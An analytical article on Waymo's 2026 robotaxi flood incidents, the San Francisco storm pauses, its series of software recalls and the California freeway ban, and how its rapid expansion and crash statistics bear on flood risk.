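Waymo never withdrew its whole fleet. The Miami Herald reported at the time that Waymo was operating normally in its markets outside the paused cities. Freeway driving resumed in Phoenix and Los Angeles that summer. KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) described a two-month pause on freeways in those cities and San Francisco because of construction zones. S&P Global had reported that Waymo would keep operating off the freeways during the pause.

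The article seems to have combined the freeway pause with the flood recall and the pauses in cities with storms. Waymo may well have audited flood zones, but most of its fleet was still carrying passengers at the time.

### The storm of 18 November

On the morning of 18 November, two months after the San Antonio relaunch, heavy rain flooded streets across San Francisco and put the revised safeguards to a public test. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents compiled from press reports. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m.

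By then, a Waymo had already stopped, at about 10:20, at Oak and Cole streets beside the Panhandle, a long strip of park. Two lanes of Oak Street were flooded, and water was spouting from manhole covers. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that the car stopped in front of the spouting water and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Julia Daniel, who filmed it, wrote that the car was in the shallowest of the flooded lanes and that the hazard was getting worse. Several Waymos had apparently stalled on the street that morning.

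At about the same time, another passenger, Edward Frazer, posted that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay. The car had pulled over at least 10 times when it came to flooded streets. He could no longer reach support and guessed that too many people were calling at once. After about 500 rides, he called this one "by far the worst ever".

Going by Frazer's account, his trip must have begun at about 8:50 a.m., roughly two hours before the pause, which gives a rough idea of how much warning Waymo had. Each time his car pulled over for water, Waymo had another sign that streets were flooding. It might have paused sooner if it had treated several such stops as a trigger, though it would then have had to get passengers like Frazer out of the cars it stopped.

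The storm also exposed a weakness in relying on staff for help. Only a few cars need help at once on an ordinary day, but a flood can cause problems for dozens within an hour, so the wait grows when help is most urgent. Frazer was trying to reach customer support, which may be separate from the remote assistance staff who respond to cars' requests for guidance, but both would face the same surge in requests.

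Another car was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. The Machine Record classes the storm under "property damage" but doesn't describe any damage to this car. The car may have driven into deep water, or stopped at the edge and stayed there. Firefighters rescued two people from cars at another junction on Bayshore Boulevard at about 10:35, so at least part of that road was dangerously flooded.

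The depth of the water around either Waymo is unknown. Barmann reported about 3 feet (91 cm) of water in the Mission District, around Harrison Street between 13th and 15th streets. That is more than twice the 42 cm at which a Jaguar I-Pace would float if it were a watertight box, but the area is notorious for flooding and is far from Oak and Cole. Daniel's description suggests that the water in the lane on Oak Street was much shallower.

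The length of the pause is also uncertain. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) attributed the pause to heavy rain and localised flooding. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) said it covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay until road conditions improved. Service was still down at 3 p.m. Barmann wrote that Waymo had suspended service for the rest of the day, but he published at 2:39 p.m., when that was still a plan. Waymo must have resumed service by Sunday 22 November, when it announced another pause.

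### A pause before the rain

The second pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, before the next storms arrived. Waymo cited "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories", according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of moist air that can bring very heavy rain. King tides, the highest tides of the year, can flood low streets near the shore even without rain.

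Waymo said it was acting "proactively". *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said on Sunday night that the company had agreed to pause service. "Agreed" could mean that the city had asked, but Lurie also said "We appreciate their decision", and the city was already asking everyone to avoid nonessential travel. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Lurie described the pause as indefinite.

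Stopping the whole service before a storm is Waymo's safest option for its own cars, because cars that are off the road can't get trapped on it. It also depends least on the driving software. However, riders lose the service for days during a holiday week, even on streets that never flood.

| Storm | Precaution | What the cars did | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 20 April | Unclear | One drove into a flood and floated away | 150 days |
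| Atlanta, 20 May | Restrictions took effect too late | One got stuck in water, others were delayed | A week |
| San Francisco, 18 November | Smaller fleet | One blocked a passable lane, another was disabled | At least four hours |
| San Francisco, 23 November | Full pause before the storm | None carried passengers | Open-ended |

### Stopping in the wrong place

On Oak Street, the car's caution made the traffic worse. Stopping is usually far less harmful than driving into deep water, but it does more harm during a flood because fewer lanes are open. If a lane carries 600 cars an hour, a robotaxi that blocks it for 10 minutes delays about 100 of them. One of the delayed vehicles could be a fire engine on its way to people stuck in a flood. Barmann did not report that any fire engine was delayed on Oak Street, though firefighters were carrying out a rescue elsewhere in the city 15 minutes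 later.

Even so, the car had reason not to drive through. Water coming out of a manhole can hide an open hole, and the car may have had no reliable way to measure the depth. The better criticism is that it stopped in a lane other drivers needed. Depending on the traffic behind it, it could perhaps have pulled to the side, backed up or turned at the junction. Frazer's car pulled over repeatedly, which delayed him but left more room for others. A fix that only teaches cars to stop for water could still leave them blocking traffic.

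### Has Waymo cured the defect?

Rachael Knudsen's car in Atlanta went into floodwater three times during one commute in May. Frazer's pulled over about 10 times during his ride in November and, by his account, never drove in. Waymo's software may have become more cautious in between, but two passengers' rides on different streets in different cities are a tiny sample, and the car on Bayshore Boulevard may have entered the water.

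The recall also concerns higher-speed roads, while the known incidents in San Francisco happened on city streets, where slower cars need far less room to stop. Before the San Antonio loss, Waymo's cars could already handle some floods at low speed, as the car in the marina car park did.

If no car drove into a flood on a fast road, that would not show that the software defect was fixed either. Waymo's interim limits are supposed to keep cars away from those roads when they are likely to flood, and California had barred the company from freeways that month. Those restrictions alone could have kept the cars out of floods on fast roads.

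The useful figure is how often a car stops when it meets a flooded lane at speed. Software that drove into the water a quarter of the time would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of stopping at all of the first 10 flooded lanes it met. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1%, Waymo would need about 300 independent encounters without a failure. Most of those would have to be on a test track or in simulation, because Waymo's own limits keep its cars away from such lanes.

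## Waymo's other software recalls, 2024 to 2026

The flood recall was Waymo's fifth, by NHTSA's recall numbers. The first four, between February 2024 and December 2025, also covered its driving software, and Waymo filed three more recalls later in 2026. Waymo had already installed a fix on every car when it filed each of the first four, but it had only restrictions in place when it filed the flood recall.

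The June 2026 recall, over freeway construction zones, was Waymo's sixth, though some reports called it the fourth. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* had already counted the December 2025 recall over school buses as the fourth. *Waymo Llc Safety Recalls*, a listing of NHTSA data from before the November recalls, shows six recalls and 13,057 vehicles. The vehicle total counts many cars several times because it adds the figures from all six recalls, and Waymo has never had anywhere near 13,000 robotaxis.

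The count also leaves out recalls by the carmakers. In March 2026, for example, JLR's *High Voltage (HV) Battery Pack Assembly Thermal Overload* (2026) gave Jaguar's repairers instructions for a battery recall of Waymo's I-Paces.

| Recall | Cars | First event cited | Safety Board decision | Remedy at filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24E013, towed truck | 444 | 11 December 2023 | 7 February 2024 | Installed by 12 January 2024 |
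| 24E049, utility pole | 672 | 21 May 2024 | 5 June 2024 | Installed by 6 June 2024 |
| 25E034, chains and gates | 1,212 | 4 December 2022 | 1 May 2025 | Installed by 26 December 2024 |
| 25E084, school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 2 December 2025 | Installed by 17 November 2025 |
| 26E026, flooded lanes | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | Restrictions only |
| 26E035, freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 | Restrictions only |
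| 26E086, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 1 October 2026 | By 19 November 2026 | Restrictions only |
| November 2026, manual traffic control | 4,488 | A collision | By 19 November 2026 | Installed by 6 November 2026 |

### A towed truck, a pole and a chain

The first recall followed two collisions with the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards while driving straight ahead in a shared turning lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right, where a Waymo approaching from behind hit it with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured no one.

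A towed vehicle normally follows directly behind the vehicle pulling it. This pickup was facing backwards with its front wheels turned, so it stayed at an angle. Waymo wrote that the ADS "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion" of such a vehicle, but didn't explain what the ADS had predicted. Waymo emphasized that the angle was persistent, which suggests that the ADS predicted the pickup would swing back behind the tow truck and clear the lane.

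The second collision illustrates a weakness of robotaxi fleets, whose cars all run much the same software and are therefore likely to repeat one another's mistakes. Later recalls show similar clusters, including seven cars that entered the same kind of freeway closure on one day in May 2026. A warning from the first car might have kept the second away from the pickup truck, but Waymo mentions none in its report.

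Waymo began installing a software fix on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January. It still hadn't decided on a recall. It discussed the collisions with NHTSA five times between 15 December and 7 February, arguing that such encounters were exceptionally rare and the damage minor. The Safety Board made its decision on the day of the last discussion. (The form gives the year as 2023, an obvious misprint for 2024.)

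Waymo wrote that it had "carefully considered points raised by NHTSA", so the agency probably influenced the decision. The fault's rarity was a weak defence anyway, because under NHTSA's guidance a known fault is enough for a recall.

The second recall also followed a crash in Phoenix, where a Waymo without passengers hit a wooden utility pole in an alley on 21 May 2024 while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that were all necessary for such a collision. The pole had to stand within the road's boundaries, with no hard edge on the map between it and the drivable surface. The perception software had to give it a low "damage score". It had to be in the car's intended path, and there could be nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

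Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs such an estimate because braking hard for every plastic bag would risk a rear-end crash. The software gave the pole far too low a score. A hard edge on the map would have kept the car away regardless of the score, but the map didn't have one there.

Waymo fixed both problems. It started updating the map on the day of the collision, installed new software between 29 May and 3 June, and had every car on the new map by 6 June, 16 days after the crash. The interim remedy for floods also used map changes, but maps are much less suited to floods than to fixed objects like utility poles, because a flood may cover one road for two hours and a different road in the next storm.

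The third recall covered a much longer series of collisions. On 13 May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's ADS, citing collisions with stationary and semi-stationary objects. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the agency asked about seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury.

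Chains are hard to detect because they are thin. From 30 metres away, a chain 1 cm thick takes up only about 0.02 degrees of the view, so most of a lidar's pulses pass above or below it. A gate is much larger, but the software may have to judge whether it is open, closed or moving. Waymo attributed the collisions to how the ADS had detected or responded to the object, which covers almost every possible cause.

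Waymo said it was already working on improvements when the investigation began. It finished installing the main update on 26 December 2024 and said the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. The last known collision happened during the installation, but the report doesn't give that car's software version. The Safety Board didn't decide on a recall until 1 May 2025, four months after the last car had received the update.

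When the car hit the pole, NHTSA had been investigating collisions with stationary objects for eight days, which may help explain why Waymo responded so quickly.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while children could still have been crossing.

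The fault came from the combination of an existing feature and a software change. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the ADS sometimes calculated that it was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way. Waymo wrote that the problem appeared only with the new release.

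The school-bus defect was unusual among Waymo's early recalls because an improvement to one part of the system had caused a problem in another. The recall covers only software from the August release until the November fix, while the production dates for the other three recalls start in March 2022. A permanent flood fix carries the same risk of side effects, since a change that makes cars stop for water could affect how they respond to wet roads, road spray or reflections.

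Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past its stop arm. Monitoring detected this, but Waymo connected it to the defect only later. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. The Field Safety Committee ordered a special update on 30 October, and every car had it by 17 November.

Waymo's cars received 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, but had no collisions related to it. The chronology mentions no restrictions during those weeks, such as keeping the cars away from school routes in the morning and afternoon. Waymo was much quicker to restrict its cars after the San Antonio flood, but took far longer to find a permanent fix.

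Before deciding on the recall, the Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo had also discussed comparative risk with NHTSA during the investigation of chains and gates. A comparison with human drivers could help determine whether a risk is unreasonable, but Waymo still issued a recall in both cases.

NHTSA was already investigating the school-bus incidents when Waymo filed the recall. BGR reported that the agency had published a letter from the Austin school district listing 19 of them. The district may have counted incidents that led to no citation or that had a different cause. In its information request, NHTSA asked about any case in which a car passed a bus whose stop arm was extended. The recall covered only cars that had stopped or were stopping and then moved on, so it would exclude a car that never slowed down.

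The fix may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering nearly 3,000 Waymos to examine whether it worked. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that most of the school-bus violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

The later violations don't prove that the original fault survived, because Waymo may have corrected the decision to move out of a bus's way while leaving other reasons for passing one. Even so, children crossing the road would still be at risk. The violations also weaken the contrast between the flood recall and the earlier ones, since having a fix on every car is only useful if the fix works.

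An inadequate repair usually leads to a replacement or refund, but that makes little sense here because Waymo owns the cars and would be refunding itself. If NHTSA finds the software inadequate, another software recall would make more sense.

### Freeway construction zones

On 20 April 2026, the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing incidents in which Waymos in Phoenix had driven past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. This had happened once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had measures in place to improve its awareness of closures and its response to them.

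Those measures didn't prevent the next cluster of incidents. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a freeway incident that month in which a Waymo carrying a San Francisco couple sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit.

Two days after the seven cars entered the closed lanes, a Waymo car drove into floodwater in Atlanta despite the company's flood restrictions. In both cases, Waymo's restrictions had failed to keep cars away from the hazard.

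The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until Waymo had identified and addressed the root causes, and the recall followed in June. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that the recall covered nearly 3,900 cars. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reported more than a dozen incidents. Waymo lists 13 but also mentions unspecified "other events", so the actual number may be higher.

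At first, this recall was much like the flood recall, because Waymo had restricted its cars but hadn't finished the fix. The main difference was that Waymo could already describe the software it planned to install. NHTSA therefore included that description in its letter and, unlike in the flood recall, didn't demand an amended report.

Waymo amended the freeway report on 2 July, 20 days after first filing it and three days after finishing the updates. Besides changes to how cars recognise and prioritise construction zones, the amended report described better responses to emergency vehicles in those zones and better ways to identify planned zones. Waymo also gave remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone, so the remedy was meant both to keep cars out and to limit the danger if one got in.

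Waymo released its freeway fix months faster than its flood fix, which it still hadn't released in early December, but the freeway fix worked only briefly.

### Closed lanes and the California ban

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes coned off for construction.

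The phrase "reduce exposure" suggests that the update tried to keep cars away from closures, though Waymo may also have changed how the cars respond to cones. It was the company's third attempt in seven months to stop cars from entering closures, after the measures in April and the software in June.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that a Waymo then tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, placed that incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco and the three-car entry on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

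Accounts differ on the date of the three-car entry. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November, while the recall report lists three cars on 9 November. These could be two separate groups, but 9 November is more likely for the entry that led to the ban, because Rivers puts that entry one day before the encounter with the police and California acted on 11 November. The latest update came between 5 and 9 November, so the date determines whether the entry happened before or after it.

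California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways that day, though it didn't announce the ban until 17 November. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo noted that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

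The DMV could act faster than NHTSA because it issues the permits Waymo needs to operate in California and could restrict them directly. NHTSA has to hear the manufacturer's objections before it can order a recall. The DMV's order applied only in California, but it didn't depend on Waymo deciding that it had a defect.

According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the restrictions cover Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing. Waymo therefore can't show that a new fix works by sending driverless cars onto California freeways. It would have to rely on simulation, test tracks, trained drivers or freeways in other states. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

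Waymo also stopped freeway driving outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where freeway driving had been allowed: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was the second such halt of the year. The first had ended less than five months earlier, when cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

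On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 cars with 5th and 6th generation systems. Waymo gave this recall a new description, but the DMV treated the incidents as the same problem recurring. The DMV's view is easier to defend, at least for the three cars that drove into coned-off construction lanes on 9 November, because the June remedy was supposed to prevent that.

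Waymo filed a second recall for the same number of cars that day, over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Shepardson reported that a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view, and the car then had a collision. Rivers described the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. The ADS may have treated the officer's disappearance as the end of the instruction. Waymo had completed the fix on 6 November, following the older pattern of repairing the software before filing the recall.

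The closed-lane recall, like the flood recall, began without a permanent remedy, but its restrictions are much stronger. Freeways are easy to mark on a map, and a car that stays off them can't enter a closed freeway lane. Floods are harder to avoid this way because they have no fixed boundary. The freeway halt also keeps cars off the fastest roads where they could encounter deep water.

### From first event to recall

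Waymo's Safety Board decided on the flood recall four days after the only event it cited. Its earlier decisions took 58 days for the towed truck, 15 days for the pole, 879 days for the chains and gates, and 71 days for the school buses. The June freeway decision also took 58 days. If Waymo met its five-day filing deadline in November, the closed-lane decision took at least 42 days.

These intervals depend on which event Waymo cited first. The 879 days for the chains and gates recall start with a single collision in December 2022, when there may not have been an obvious pattern. The decision came 353 days after NHTSA opened its investigation, which is still slow. Waymo's chronology for the flood recall starts with the San Antonio loss and leaves out the cars that drove into water in Phoenix and Austin in 2025. If any of those cars had the same defect, the decision took months.

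Comparing the dates of repair and recall is better because it doesn't depend on the first event. The Board made its decision 26 days after Waymo finished the fix for towed vehicles, 126 days after the fix for chains and gates, and 15 days after the fix for school buses. For the pole, it decided the day before the last cars received their new maps. These recalls were largely a formal record of work Waymo had already done.

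Waymo's language fits this interpretation. In the first two reports, the Board found that the circumstances warranted a report "to fulfill relevant notification obligations". The third report used similar wording but added a decision to "conduct a recall". From the school-bus report onwards, Waymo wrote simply that the Board had decided to conduct a recall.

If Waymo had waited for a permanent fix in the flood case, the defect would have gone unreported for months. Losing a car was also harder to dismiss than scraping a pickup, and NHTSA already had two investigations of Waymo open. Any of these could explain the quick decision, but Waymo hasn't given its reasons.

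Filing early benefits the public. NHTSA announced the flood recall 22 days after the San Antonio loss, while the recall over chains and gates came more than two years after the first collision. Until then, riders had no recall notice that some of the cars they used could drive into a gate. Early filing also fits the law better, since the duty to report applies even before a repair is ready.

The disadvantage is that cars still carrying passengers may have the defect. The quality of the restrictions therefore matters more in the flood recall than in the four earlier recalls, when the cars already had new software.

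Three of the earlier forms have submission dates one or two working days after the five-day deadline. These forms are probably later versions, like the published flood report, so the dates don't show that Waymo filed late.

### How fully Waymo explained each defect

Waymo left the cause field blank or marked it "NR" (not reported) in all six recall reports from 24E013 to 26E035. Any explanation appears in the defect description instead, and the amount of detail varies widely.

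The school-bus report is the clearest. It identifies the release in which the problem appeared, the change that triggered it and the rule that produced the wrong response, so an engineer outside Waymo could understand roughly what happened and what the fix had to change. The pole report is nearly as useful because it gives the exact combination of conditions, but it doesn't explain why a wooden pole received a low damage score.

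The report on the towed truck describes the pickup's unusual position in detail but states only that the ADS predicted its motion incorrectly. The June freeway report joins two possible causes with "and/or", so it is unclear how many cars failed to recognise a construction zone and how many recognised it but prioritised another hazard.

The report on chains and gates is almost as vague as the flood report, even though Waymo had more than two years to study the collisions and had already fixed the software. It may have been hard to summarise 16 collisions with different objects in one explanation. Still, the four-day decision doesn't fully explain why the flood report is so thin, because Waymo can know enough to install a fix and still publish very little about the cause.

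The school-bus report, like the June freeway report, offers some support for the theory that the ADS gave too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road. Near school buses, the ADS prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped. A car that slowed for deep water but drove on could have made the same kind of mistake. But the collisions with the pole and the pickup came from misjudging an object or its motion, and the San Antonio car could just as well have misjudged the water's depth.

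## The expansion to 11 cities

Waymo lost a car in San Antonio during its fastest expansion. The company took almost five years, from October 2020 to June 2025, to start service in its first five cities. It then added six more in under 11 weeks, between 22 January and 7 April 2026.

| City | First public riders | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 8 October 2020 | Later, once a waiting list cleared |
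| San Francisco | Late 2022 | 25 June 2024 |
| Los Angeles | March 2024 | 12 November 2024 |
| Austin | 4 March 2025 | Same day, through Uber |
| Atlanta | 24 June 2025 | Same day, through Uber |
| Miami | 22 January 2026 | 15 April 2026 |
| Orlando | 24 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 |
| Dallas | 24 February 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| Houston | 24 February 2026 | 20 August 2026 |
| San Antonio | 24 February 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
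| Nashville | 7 April 2026 | 25 June 2026 |

Most of these dates come from Waymo's announcements, starting with the Phoenix opening (Waymo, 2020). The San Francisco service began without fares, and Waymo (2023) later announced a permit to charge for driverless rides there. Axios' *Waymo opens driverless car services to anyone in San Francisco* (2024) and Liedtke (2024) give the exact days on which Waymo dropped its waiting lists in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The Austin date is from Liedtke's *Uber and Waymo launch driverless ride service in Austin* (2025), and Transport Topics reproduces Waymo's Atlanta post.

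Waymo had reached 11 cities by the end of April 2026, before NHTSA published the flood recall in May. Waymo's list of updates dates the Nashville opening to 7 April, and Government Technology reported the figure of 11 later that month. Waymo lost the San Antonio car 55 days after opening there and 13 days after opening in Nashville.

### Open, invitation-only and closed

When NHTSA announced the recall on 12 May, Waymo's service was open to everyone in seven of the 11 cities. Dallas, Houston and Nashville were admitting riders gradually from a list, so most people there could not get a ride. San Antonio was closed to passengers, which left ten cities with a working service.

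On 8 July, Waymo wrote that it had "over 10 cities where anyone" could download an app and hail a car. By its own announcements, the number was eight, because Dallas and Houston still had waiting lists and San Antonio was still closed. Quartz (2026) also included San Antonio when it named the 11 cities that day.

The number of cities rose to 14 on 1 September, when Waymo invited its first public riders in Tampa, San Diego and Denver. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) reports that the service covers only part of each city. Las Vegas became the 15th city by late October, but Waymo was still admitting riders there gradually, within a 24-square-mile area.

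### Cars, rides and miles

Waymo's fleet, ridership and mileage all grew several times over between 2024 and 2026.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in a recall | 672 (June) | 3,067 (December) | 4,488 (November) |
| Rides a week | Tens of thousands (June) | Over 250,000 (May) | Over 500,000 (May) |
| Driverless miles to date | 22 million (June) | 127 million (September) | Over 300 million (October) |

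The recall figures are only a rough guide to the size of the fleet, because each one counts the cars that ran certain software. In May 2025, for example, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars, but KSL's *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving vehicles in US after minor collisions* reported that the company had more than 1,500 on the road. Waymo had finished replacing the recalled software in December 2024, so the recall count probably excludes cars added after that.

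Most of the growth seems to have come from Jaguars. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* reported that about 300 Ojai vans were in commercial service when Waymo opened them to all riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

Waymo (2024) reported tens of thousands of weekly trips when it opened its San Francisco service to everyone. By February 2026, weekly trips had passed 400,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Waymo aimed for one million a week by the end of 2026, about double what it reported in May.

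Waymo (2024) had analysed 22 million driverless miles to the end of June 2024. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covers the period to September 2025, and *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported the 300 million mark in late October 2026. Waymo averaged about 7 million miles a month between June 2024 and September 2025, and about 16 million a month over the next nine months, to June 2026.

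### Wetter cities

All six cities that Waymo opened in early 2026 get more rain than the three western cities where it began. Phoenix gets about 7 inches (180 mm) in an average year, downtown Los Angeles about 14 and San Francisco about 23. San Antonio gets about 32 inches and Dallas about 37. Nashville, Houston and Orlando each get around 50, and Miami gets about 67 (1,700 mm).

Annual rainfall is a crude measure of flash-flood risk, because streets flood when more rain falls in an hour than the ground and drains can take. Miami gets twice as much rain as San Antonio, but it is flat, so water tends to collect there instead of rushing down creeks. Houston is also flat, and its clay soils and slow bayous drain poorly. Nashville has hills and fast creeks. Even Phoenix can flood badly, since summer storms drop their rain on hard ground and some roads cross washes, stream beds that are normally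 dry.

Waymo's weather restrictions are harder to use in Texas and the Southeast than in San Francisco and Los Angeles because the company has less time and a less precise forecast. The two California cities get most of their rain in winter, from large weather systems that forecasters can often see coming days ahead. Waymo used that warning when it paused its San Francisco service before the storms of 23 November. Texas and the Southeast get more of their heavy rain from thunderstorms, which can flood one district within an hour and leave the next one dry.

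The difference in climate doesn't explain everything, because Waymos carrying passengers also drove into water and got stuck in Phoenix during the September 2025 storm. Nobody was hurt, according to Government Technology, but the cars had to be towed. By then, Waymo had been running a public driverless service in Phoenix for almost five years and knew the streets there about as well as in any other city.

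Two months after the Phoenix storm, Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced driverless operations in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Waymo wrote that removing the human driver had become "routine".

### What Waymo's crash statistics measure

Waymo's main argument for expanding is that its cars crash less often than people do. On its safety data page, Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

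Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires it to file. It calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Without the correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

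Waymo researchers developed the method, and Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe it in a peer-reviewed paper. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, reached a similar result for injuries. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

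The IIHS found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. A good average can therefore hide a weaker record in a new city, at least until Waymo has driven enough miles there for a reliable comparison.

Critics have pointed to several limits of the IIHS comparison:

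- Nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven without passengers, according to TechSpot, so its crashes had fewer people to injure.
- Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes at low speed are usually less severe.
- The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.
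- Waymo did not use freeways during the study period. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that they account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes.

The freeway point may count in Waymo's favour, because freeways typically have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures, but they can't explain why Waymo also had fewer crashes of all kinds. It seems fairly clear that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on the streets where Waymo has driven most.

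Waymo's injury figures are a poor measure of the risk from floods, because a car that gets stuck in water or floats away doesn't count as an injury crash if nobody is hurt. The loss in San Antonio would therefore add nothing to those figures, and nor would the Phoenix strandings, even though there were passengers on board.

Most of the 271.3 million miles also come from dry places. Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles account for 89%, and Austin and Atlanta for the rest. None come from San Antonio or the other five cities that Waymo opened in early 2026.

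Weather also affects the comparison, because Waymo can stop its cars during a storm, while the human figures include people who keep driving. Keeping cars off the road is a good safety measure, but it isn't evidence of how well they handle a flooded lane.

### Did Waymo expand too fast?

Waymo may have entered new cities before it was ready for their weather. But a growing fleet can also run into rare problems more often, even if each mile becomes safer. Waymo's monthly mileage grew about 2.3-fold between the two periods above, so its rate of flood incidents per mile would have had to fall by 56% to keep the monthly total the same.

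Extra mileage alone is a poor explanation for San Antonio, however, where two Waymo cars drove into floodwater in 55 days. If Waymo had 50 cars there, each driving 150 miles a day (roughly what its fleet-wide mileage implies), they would have covered about 410,000 miles in that time. In Phoenix, Waymo had driven 92 million miles by June 2026. Even if its cars had driven into floodwater there 20 times, far more than the handful of publicly known cases, the same rate would mean only 0.09 expected incidents in San Antonio.

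At that rate, the chance of two or more would be about 0.4%. San Antonio stands out partly because it had the worst result of six new cities, but the chance of such a result in at least one of six similar cities would be only about 2%. So something about San Antonio probably made floods more likely per mile.

The cause could have been more water, or a system less able to deal with the water it encountered. Counts of miles and incidents can't distinguish between these explanations, as an example with invented numbers shows.

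| City | Miles | Flooded lanes met | Lanes entered | Entries per million miles | Share entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, dry city | 10 million | 20 | 4 | 0.4 | 20% |
| New, wet city, same performance | 1 million | 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| New, wet city, worse performance | 1 million | 20 | 12 | 12 | 60% |

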